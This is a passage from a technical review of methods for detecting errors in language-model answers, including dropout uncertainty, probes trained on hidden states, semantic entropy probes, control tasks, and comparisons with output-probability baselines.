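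Sengupta and colleagues also argue that the entropy of one ordinary pass, without dropout, can substitute for the mutual information from many dropout passes, and they use this to save computation during training. Large language models tend to be overconfident, so each masked version may be almost certain of its next token. The expected entropy would then be close to zero, and the mutual information would nearly equal the total entropy. If an ordinary pass gives about the same probabilities as the average over masks, its entropy would also be close to the total entropy. For error detection, this would mean that many dropout passes reveal little more than one ordinary pass. But the near-certainty of each masked version and the match in probabilities are both assumptions, and the second may well fail when the masked versions contradict each other, which is when a detector is needed.

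Dropout can also help to train a different kind of detector. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies dropout to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to create artificial uncertainty, and trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise that uncertainty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, a probe that read the activations after the answer had an AUROC of 0.708 if the training dropout was in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and 0.657 if it was in the MLPs. Probes that read the activations before the answer had an AUROC of 0.563 with attention dropout and 0.486 with MLP dropout, which is slightly worse than guessing. The paper's explanation is that noise in the attention layers enters the computation earlier and passes through more of the model's normal processing, so the result looks more like real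 uncertainty.

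## Classifiers trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model's output is wrong. Token probabilities and dropout scores come from fixed formulas, which researchers chose because they expected low probability or instability to accompany errors. A probe instead learns from labelled examples which activation patterns accompany errors. It can therefore use signs of error that nobody anticipated, but it can also learn patterns that accompany errors only in its training examples.

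### How to build a probe

The usual recipe has six steps:

1. Give the model several thousand questions with known answers, and store what it writes.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Pick a layer and a token, and save the hidden state h at that point for every answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression. This finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is as close as possible to 1 for wrong answers and to 0 for right ones. (To get w·h, multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results.)
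5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and tokens, and keep the combination with the highest AUROC on validation questions set aside for this choice.
6. Measure the AUROC of the chosen probe on test questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and two wrong answers have hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 3) while two right answers have (1, 2) and (3, 4). No threshold on either number alone separates the wrong answers from the right ones. But the first number minus the second is 1 for both wrong answers and −1 for both right ones, and logistic regression can use this difference to separate them. With the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, the weights are 0.67 and −0.67, and b is 0. The wrong answers then get p = 0.66 and the right ones 0.34. A new answer at (5, 3) gets sigmoid(1.34), or 0.79, so the probe gives it a higher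 probability of being wrong than any training example.

Larger weights would fit the four examples even better. Weights of 5 and −5 would give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, which are far too confident for a classifier trained on four answers. The default settings prevent this by penalizing the squared weights.

Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in a typical model of 8 billion parameters. If a probe has more weights than training examples, it can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its performance on new questions is informative. Discarding most of the numbers can help. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) reduced the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B from 2,560 numbers to 250. AUROC on unseen questions rose by 0.06, to 0.69, for medical questions and by 0.04, to 0.81, for questions about a given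 passage.

### From supplied statements to a model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a small neural network, and Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, from the middle layer to the last. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which statements were true.

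Azaria and Mitchell used both statements they gave the model and statements the model generated. A supplied false statement, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", may be one the model would almost never write. When a model makes its own mistake with greedy decoding, every token is the one it rated most probable. An error detector has to distinguish these mistakes from correct answers, which is usually harder than recognizing supplied false statements.

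### Reading the exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues studied mistakes of this second sort in four models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, and the "Instruct" version of each, which has further training in following instructions. The models answered in their own words, with greedy decoding. Most of the ten datasets had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing, and they covered quite different skills:

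- TriviaQA has trivia questions, and the researchers' own Movies dataset asks who played a given character in a film.
- HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. The researchers used it both with and without supporting documents, which makes two datasets.
- Natural Questions appears here with the relevant Wikipedia text.
- Winogrande and Winobias ask whom or what a pronoun refers to. In Winobias, the right answer sometimes contradicts a gender stereotype.
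- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- Math has arithmetic word problems.
- IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative.

Earlier probes usually read activations at the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead read them at the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens whose change would alter whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because replacing it would make the answer wrong, while replacing "iconic" would not.

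The researchers used simple rules to find these tokens in tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they searched the text for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five attempts, and checked that the result occurred in the text. They dropped questions for which this failed. A detector in use has no reference answer, but the copying step can work without one. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models extracted the short answers from their own outputs 95% to 99% of the time.

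The probes' AUROC followed a consistent pattern. It was fairly high right after the question, fell as the model began its answer, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again somewhat towards the end. The table compares the probes with scores based on logits, the model's raw outputs before softmax.

| Detector | Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA |
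|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole answer | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Minimum logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, replacing the mean logit with the minimum logit at the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.15, and using a probe at the same position added another 0.10. More than half of the total gain therefore came from a better output score, which requires no training.

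The probe's advantage over token probabilities can also disappear. For the base version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the minimum token probability within the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, slightly above the probe's 0.84. For the Instruct version, the token probability's AUROC was only 0.74, while the probe's was 0.85. This fits the earlier finding that training after pretraining can make token probabilities less informative.

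The high scores on Winobias call for caution because a probe that read only the question already reached 0.82. It may have learned to recognise sentences that contradict a stereotype, which language models often get wrong. That would help detect this bias, but it wouldn't require any information about whether the answer is true.

Another experiment reduces this concern for some tasks. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. All 30 answered the same question, so recognising difficult questions couldn't help the probe choose between them. On Math, Mistral-7B-Instruct got 55% right with greedy decoding, 57% with the most common answer and 70% with the probe's choice. On trivia, the same model got 63%, 67% and 71%. But the base version of Mistral got 63%, 65% and 62% on trivia, so the probe didn't improve its accuracy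 there.

### Transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues also tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which seems to support earlier claims that models represent truth in one general way. However, the researchers used the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on a new task counts as 0.7. Someone without labelled examples from that task couldn't know that the probe's outputs needed reversing.

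When the researchers subtracted the AUROC of the minimum logit at the exact answer, little of the apparent transfer remained, and it was mostly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which require common-sense reasoning. There was also some unexplained transfer between trivia and arithmetic, stronger in one direction than the other.

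Orgad and colleagues recommend deploying a probe for a specific task, such as arithmetic, and caution against relying on it for unrelated ones. This suits a company whose system answers one kind of question, since the company can label a sample of real answers and train the probe on those. It is a serious problem for a general chatbot, because a probe trained on trivia still produces a number between 0 and 1 for a question about contract law, and the number doesn't indicate that the question is unlike the training data.

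Two papers from 2026 report that transfer is difficult. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. The datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Ordinary probes had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reported better transfer in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Probes trained only on TriviaQA reached 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. All three datasets test factual knowledge, so Orgad and colleagues would expect this kind of transfer. The paper also balanced its training labels so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning which answers are usually wrong regardless of the question. Such shortcuts are one reason for poor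 transfer, because they depend on the mix of answers in a particular dataset.

### Reading activations before the answer

A probe on the activations at the end of the question can predict an error before the model has written anything. The system can then refuse, search for documents or pass the question to a person. However, the probe gives every possible answer to the question the same score, as output diversity under dropout does.

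Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, trained small neural networks on the hidden states of the question alone. They balanced right and wrong answers in the training data and report accuracy instead of AUROC, so guessing would score about 50%. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, accuracy was 77.1% on Natural Questions and 78.8% on school mathematics. Adding the hidden states of the answer raised these to 81.0% and 82.7%. Much of the information the classifiers used was therefore present before the answer, even in a fairly large model.

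Some of this information may be about the type of question rather than the model's knowledge. On questions from MMLU, a broad exam, the classifier for Llama 2 7B was 91.9% accurate when given the whole question and 91.7% accurate when the question's last three tokens were removed. If a model nearly always gets certain subjects or formats wrong, a classifier can predict those errors just by recognising the subject or format.

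*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) checks for one such shortcut, prompt length, using 444 programming tasks and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88, whether the model's first attempt would be correct. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state value that could be linearly predicted from prompt length, the probe still reached 0.84, so length explains only a small part of its success. Other signs of difficulty, such as the topic, could still contribute.

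### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

Steps 1 and 2 of the recipe require known answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this by training the probe to predict semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings. For each training question, they:

1. generate one answer with greedy decoding and save a hidden state from it;
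2. sample ten more answers and group them by meaning;
3. calculate the entropy over the groups;
4. label the question "high" or "low", with a cut-off that makes the values within each of the two classes as similar as possible;
5. fit a logistic regression that predicts this label from the saved hidden state.

The sampling is needed only for training. The trained probe uses one hidden state, taken from a single answer or from the end of the question, to estimate the result that would otherwise require sampling ten more answers.

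Semantic entropy probes were compared with ordinary probes, which are trained on correctness, on four question-answering datasets. The two kinds detected wrong answers about equally well on the datasets used for training. On other datasets, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.077 for Llama 2 7B and 0.062 for Llama 3 70B with answers a sentence long. They still did worse than calculating semantic entropy from ten new answers.

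Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better transfer. First, uncertainty about meaning is a property of the model, so the activations may represent it more directly than they represent agreement with an outside reference. Second, a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects in its training set the model is bad at, which doesn't help with questions about other subjects. Noisy labels could also contribute, because the researchers graded the short answers by word overlap.

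Researchers tested whether the probe responds to actual uncertainty by giving Llama 2 7B background text that contained the answers to trivia questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no questions with background text.

On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, probes for Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very well even from early layers. Many BioASQ questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could predict semantic entropy by recognising the form of the question.

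A semantic entropy probe also has the main weakness of semantic entropy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the training label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to classify such cases as safe.

### Creating wrong answers with dropout

Probes are also hard to train on strong models, which answer nearly every question correctly in many of the available training datasets. With so few errors to learn from, a probe may learn to predict success every time. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* avoids this problem by deliberately making the model worse. The probes trained on a model with dropout, described at the end of the previous section, come from this paper.

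The researchers chose about 1,000 easy questions on science and common sense, which all their models answered with more than 90% accuracy. They ran each model on these questions with dropout in its attention layers, recorded which answers were right, and trained a probe on the weakened model's hidden states. They then applied the probe to the original model, without dropout, on much harder questions. An alternative to dropout was unlearning, which deliberately makes the model forget the easy questions.

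Choosing the dropout rate would normally require hard questions with known answers, but the method assumes these are unavailable. The researchers instead chose the rate at which the probe's estimates for easy questions varied most, because a probe that gives every easy question the same confidence has learned little about uncertainty.

The method improved calibration much more than ranking. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 24.7% of the time. For a probe applied after the answer, training with dropout instead of without it reduced the calibration error from 0.55 to 0.18 and the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.23, but AUROC worsened from 0.69 to 0.62. A forecast that gave every answer a 24.7% chance of being right would have had a Brier score of 0.19, better than either probe.

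With dropout training, AUROC fell in 6 of 12 comparisons across three models, two hard datasets and two reading positions. Five of the falls were among the six probes that read activations after the answer, which were generally the better ones before dropout training. Calibration also tended to worsen on easy questions, with Llama's calibration error rising from 0.05 to 0.20. Dropout training therefore makes sense if the system shows its confidence to users and is likely to receive hard questions. The evidence doesn't favour it for ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

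### Adding trainable inputs

All the probes described so far read hidden states that the model would have produced anyway. Mrykhin and Malykh first change the hidden states to make signs of error easier to detect. They insert a few extra vectors among those that represent the text, typically about five at the beginning. Training adjusts these vectors and the probe's weights but leaves the model's weights fixed. For Qwen3 8B, five vectors and a probe have about 25,000 trainable parameters in total, compared with 8 billion parameters in the model.

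The table shows AUROC for an ordinary probe and for a prompt embedding probe, both applied after the answer. Each probe was tested on the dataset its training questions came from.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

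Eight of the nine gains were statistically reliable, all except the smallest model's on MedQA. The gains on trivia and medicine were largest for the 32-billion-parameter model, so ordinary probes may leave more information unused in larger models. In eight of nine cases, the new probes did better with only the question than ordinary probes did with the answer included.

Training takes far more computation than it does for an ordinary probe, because every update requires running the text through the whole model, whereas an ordinary probe can reuse saved hidden states. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 graphics processor for Qwen3 8B on trivia, and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The extra vectors also didn't solve the transfer problem. On datasets missing from the training data, the new probes scored 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on MedQA and 0.52 on GSM8K.

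Mrykhin and Malykh also used probes trained on one model's activations to detect errors in another model's answers. The probe built on Qwen3 32B was the best detector for most sources of answers, even when the source was a smaller model. Much of the probes' success on trivia may therefore come from a capable model processing the question and answer and representing whether they fit together, rather than from information about the mistakes that only the answering model has.

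### Using many layers

Some detectors combine activations from layers throughout the model. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, compute statistics for each layer in a set, such as the length of its activation vector, the spread of the vector's values and the share of values close to zero. A larger classifier then processes how these statistics change from layer to layer, a sequence they call the trajectory. With Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.986 on English questions.

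This figure is weak evidence of how well the method finds a model's own errors. For TriviaQA, the right answers were the dataset's reference answers, while Gemma 2 2B, a different and much smaller model, wrote the wrong ones. A classifier could do well by distinguishing the style of the reference answers from Gemma's style. The other dataset, HaluEval, has a similar weakness.

### A layer-by-layer comparison on 4-bit models

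Many people run open-weight models in compressed form. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 lets an 8-billion-parameter model fit on an ordinary graphics card, but the rounding changes the activations slightly. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained a probe at every layer of three such models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers and Qwen has 28.

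| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| HaluEval | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | 1.000 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.000 (17) |

These scores are much higher than those of Orgad and colleagues because the task was easier. The datasets supplied both the right and the wrong answers, and the models only read them. Each dataset also had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing, so a score of about 0.91 is uncertain by roughly 0.03. Aiersilan's conclusion that probes remain effective after compression seems plausible, but the study didn't test uncompressed models, so it can't show how much compression weakens the probes.

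The same set-up explains the poor results of methods based on repeated sampling, none of which exceeded an AUROC of 0.541. One of them, EigenScore, needs no labels and measures how widely the hidden states of ten sampled answers are spread. The scores from these methods depend only on the question, so if a dataset pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, both answers should get the same score apart from chance, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch, so the comparison isn't evidence that probes are better than sampling.

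Another label-free signal is the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely a token's attention is spread across earlier tokens. In the first layer, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval. The first layer does very little processing, so the signal probably reflects surface differences, such as the length of the answer or the words it shares with the supplied evidence. It worked much worse on datasets without an evidence passage.

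On the three natural-language datasets, the best layers were around the middle of Llama and Mistral and about two thirds of the way through Qwen. Using one fixed layer for each model would have lowered AUROC by at most 0.02. Mrykhin and Malykh found that later layers worked best in Qwen3, typically the 25th of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model and the 57th of 64 in the largest. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the very last layers can be worse for longer answers because they mostly predict the next token, which often depends on grammar rather than on whether the answer is right. The best layer varies enough between models that choosing it still requires validation data.

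Aiersilan's study also compared logistic regression with small neural networks and found that their AUROC never differed by more than 0.01. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) got a similar result with 100 examples from Qwen2.5 3B, where logistic regression scored 0.955 and a neural network 0.944. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, however, found that non-linear probes did better than linear ones. Logistic regression is a sensible default when the training and test questions are alike, but a more flexible probe may be worth trying when it must transfer to new datasets.

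Tests on larger models are still limited, and the largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) includes some models of this size. It trains probes on tool calls, which are requests a model writes to run other programs, and fits a separate probe for every layer using the last token of each call. Testing on tool calls as well as quiz questions is useful because a wrong call can cause an action before anyone has read the output.

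## What activations add to confidence scores

A high AUROC shows that a probe can predict errors. It doesn't show that the activations contain information the output lacks, or that the model itself uses the information the probe reads, though people often take it as evidence for both. If token probabilities reach the same AUROC on the same answers, the probe may add no information to them. Even a probe that predicts errors better than every output score may read something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, just as the warmth of a computer's case can indicate how hard the processor is working without adding to its workload.

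Researchers have to combine activations with a detector that already uses the output to find out whether the activations add anything. They also have to change the activations and observe the effect to find out whether the model uses the information in them. Even the claim that a probe predicts errors needs checking, because the probe may succeed for the wrong reason.

### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

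One such reason is that a probe may have learned only which topics a model is bad at. In an example from *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a model makes more mistakes on history than on other subjects, so the probe flags a question about Abraham Lincoln even though the model has the right answer. Many of these shortcuts are hard to spot, so the paper proposes a way to estimate their total effect without listing them.

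The length and layout of an answer can also indicate errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked Qwen2.5 7B for the official codes of computer security weaknesses and attack techniques. A classifier given only the form of each response, such as its length and the number of codes in it, detected invented codes with an AUROC of 0.67. Another given only the prompt reached 0.65. If the hidden states also reflect length and topic, a probe could match these scores without any information about whether a code exists.

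Some datasets contain traces of how they were built that let a detector score well without using activations. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which supply the answers in the model's input. As a control, they used a score that only compares the wording of each answer with the reference answer. On HaluEval, this control had an AUROC of 0.98, while their own probe, DRIFT, which uses differences between the hidden states of four layers, had 0.96. When they repeated the test on answers the model wrote freely, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

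That fall is better evidence than the control score. The control uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. It shows that true and false answers differ in wording, but not that a given probe relies on the difference. Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe scored 0.54 on HaluEval, so it evidently didn't rely on it. Still, the drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is a good reason to disregard very high scores on HaluEval, including Aiersilan's 0.998.

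Probes did much better on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. With Llama 3.3 70B, DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's probe both scored 0.91, and each averaged 0.88 over twelve models. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, both scored below 0.5.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The wording control scores about 0.50 on HaluBench in one diagram but 0.77 in the main table. The higher score would mean that wording explains a good part of the probes' success there too. The text also says that no method exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists one at 0.78.

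### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also memorise its way to a good score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, originally for probes that predict grammatical properties. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, it could simply learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. The test has four steps:

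1. Give every distinct word a random label, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs.
2. Relabel the whole dataset in this way.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the original probe.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones its selectivity. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising words. In an example from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method was about 94.3% accurate on the real labels and 74.5% on random ones, a selectivity of 19.8 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is an argument for using logistic regression.

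*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task may be too unlike the real task for a fair comparison, because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. The word "love", for example, always has the same label in a control task but can be a noun or a verb in real language. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Judged by selectivity, its own method seemed the most prone to learning the task itself, but its other experiments suggested the opposite.

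A control for an error detector has to target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning leads to success when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B, so they use more than position. Shuffling labels among questions on the same topic would similarly test for the history shortcut.

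Shuffling all the labels at once can't reveal a flaw in the dataset, such as false answers being worded differently from true ones. The wording matches the real labels but not the shuffled ones, so selectivity, the gap in performance between the two, is high. High selectivity can therefore come from the wording, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. In *PARALLAX*, for example, one method had an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval and 0.50 after the researchers shuffled the test labels, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the 1.00 to how the dataset was constructed.

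### Comparing the signals one at a time

*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) tested whether activations predict errors better than output probabilities do. Six models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters answered trivia questions and questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces. One classifier received the softmax probabilities for the first token of the response, and another received the last layer's activations at the same point. Two more used attention scores and a measure of how much each word of the question influenced the output. The activation classifier had a higher AUROC than the softmax classifier in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.725 compared with 0.655.

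The comparison probably understates how useful the probabilities are. About 96% of the responses started with a line break, so the classifier that used them was mostly given the probabilities of different ways to begin a response rather than of different answers. Combining the signals over all tokens brought no meaningful improvement, but averaging dilutes the signal from the few tokens that state the answer.

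Snyder and colleagues then trained one classifier on all four signals, and it did no better than the classifiers trained on each signal separately. With Falcon 40B, it never scored above 0.68, while activations alone scored at least 0.70 on every question set. Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, so this classifier must have failed to make full use of its inputs. The researchers suspect that the large number of inputs and the classifier's mixed design caused the problem. The result doesn't show whether activations and probabilities complement each other.

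Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got the opposite ranking. They tested seven models on 500 trivia questions, and the length-corrected probability of the answer beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for the probability and 0.671 for the probe. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the largest in the results table is 0.101, for Pythia 6.9B.) These probes were trained on only about 400 answers, compared with roughly 6,000 to 8,000 in the study by Snyder and colleagues. They also used only the first five positions of the response, while the confidence score covered all of it. The ranking depends a good deal on how well researchers build each detector.

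A more useful experiment tests whether the probe and the output score together beat the output score alone. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) did this on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The output score was the softmax probability of the chosen letter, the probe used the activations at that letter, and a logistic regression combined the two. The table gives the AUROC.

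| Model | Probability alone | Probe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.827 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the probe (0.805) and the probability performed almost equally well, and combining them added only 0.002. Their scores had a correlation of 0.92, so the probe mostly recovered the confidence that was already visible in the output. The probe's result alone would not have shown this overlap. For Ministral, the gain from combining them was not statistically significant.

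The gain for Qwen3 is so large because the probability of the letter was a very poor signal. Other information from the output, such as agreement between sampled answers, might have produced much of the same gain without activations. The paper's main proposal, a set of linear models that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, improved on the plain activations by less than 0.001 for every model.

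On open trivia questions, a probe beat semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.11. The study didn't combine the two, so the result doesn't show how much the probe would add to semantic entropy.

### Conditional gain

A single output score is an easy baseline to beat. Li, Ma and Wang therefore combined many kinds of output information and measured what activations added to all of them together. They define the conditional gain as

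AUROC(output information + activations) − AUROC(output information)

The output information came in five blocks:

- the answer itself, meaning the code or the letter that the model gave;
- its surface form, such as length and layout;
- the text of the response or of the chosen option;
- signals from generation and sampling, such as token probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated answers;
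- the prompt.

The researchers combined the five blocks by stacking, which meant training a separate logistic regression on each block and then another on the five resulting scores. The version with activations added a sixth score from a probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the model. During training, each answer's scores came from classifiers that had not been trained on that answer, which kept the final regression from relying on memorised scores. The researchers also checked that the combined baseline was at most 0.02 worse than any single block. The four-signal classifier of Snyder and colleagues would probably have failed such a check.

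Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each did two tasks. In the recall task, they had to give the code for a weakness or an attack technique from its name and description. A response counted as wrong if it contained a code that doesn't exist, so a real code for the wrong weakness counted as right. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity, and its baseline in the table includes the model's full response and the text of the option it chose.

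| Model and task | Output only | Activations only | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.039 |

The probes were much more accurate on the recall task, but they added far less there because the baseline left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the code alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, perhaps because the same invented codes kept coming up and a classifier could memorise them. The baseline's AUROC was 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.011. Li and colleagues also tried a better way of reading the activations, which was to turn each code into a separate statement that the code exists. This raised the probe's AUROC from 0.944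 to 0.978, but the conditional gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

Gains in AUROC are hard to compare between tasks because AUROC cannot exceed 1. For Llama, adding activations reduced the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order (1 − AUROC) from 2.9% to 2.5% on recall and from 23% to 19% on multiple choice. These are reductions of 14% and 17%, so relative to the room for improvement, activations helped almost as much on recall as on multiple choice.

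The ceiling may also be lower in practice, because invented codes that were not in the detector's training data will appear in deployment. Li and colleagues could not test this with completely separate training and test codes, because shared codes and prompts linked 99% of the responses. As a partial substitute, they divided the codes into five groups and judged each response only by its codes from the group being tested. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.81, and the conditional gain rose to 0.029.

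The gain from activations can also be larger because the baseline is weaker. In the main analysis, the multiple-choice baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the full response, and Llama's gain was 0.060. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters. When the baseline included these explanations, the gain fell to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent gain was available from the text alone. Qwen usually gave just a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

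Removing the generation and sampling signals had a much bigger effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline dropped from 0.820 to 0.568, and the conditional gain from activations rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the complete detector got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825. Reporting only the gain could therefore make activations look nine times as valuable, simply because the baseline lacked the best output signals. Even the full baseline was slightly weak, since the block of generation and sampling signals scored 0.826 alone for Qwen, compared with 0.820 for all five blocks together. Adding activations and the other blocks to that block raised the score by 0.023.

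The evidence comes from two fairly small models and one subject. The baseline also uses six responses to each question, so activations may add more than the table shows when only one response is available.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Roy and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Their vector was the average difference between the activations of right and wrong answers, which gives a direction similar to the one a probe uses. They added it to one layer just before the model began its answer, at six strengths, three towards right answers and three towards wrong ones. If the model used this direction to decide what to write, steering towards right answers might correct some wrong ones. It corrected none in any of the seven models tested, which had 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

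Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or adding one vector at a single point may be too crude to work. A third possibility is that the direction contains information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong but not about what the right answer is, so pushing a model away from "Sydney" wouldn't lead it to "Canberra". It is also surprising that steering corrected no wrong answers, since random changes to a model usually correct at least a few. Counting how many answers changed at all would help show whether the steering was too weak.

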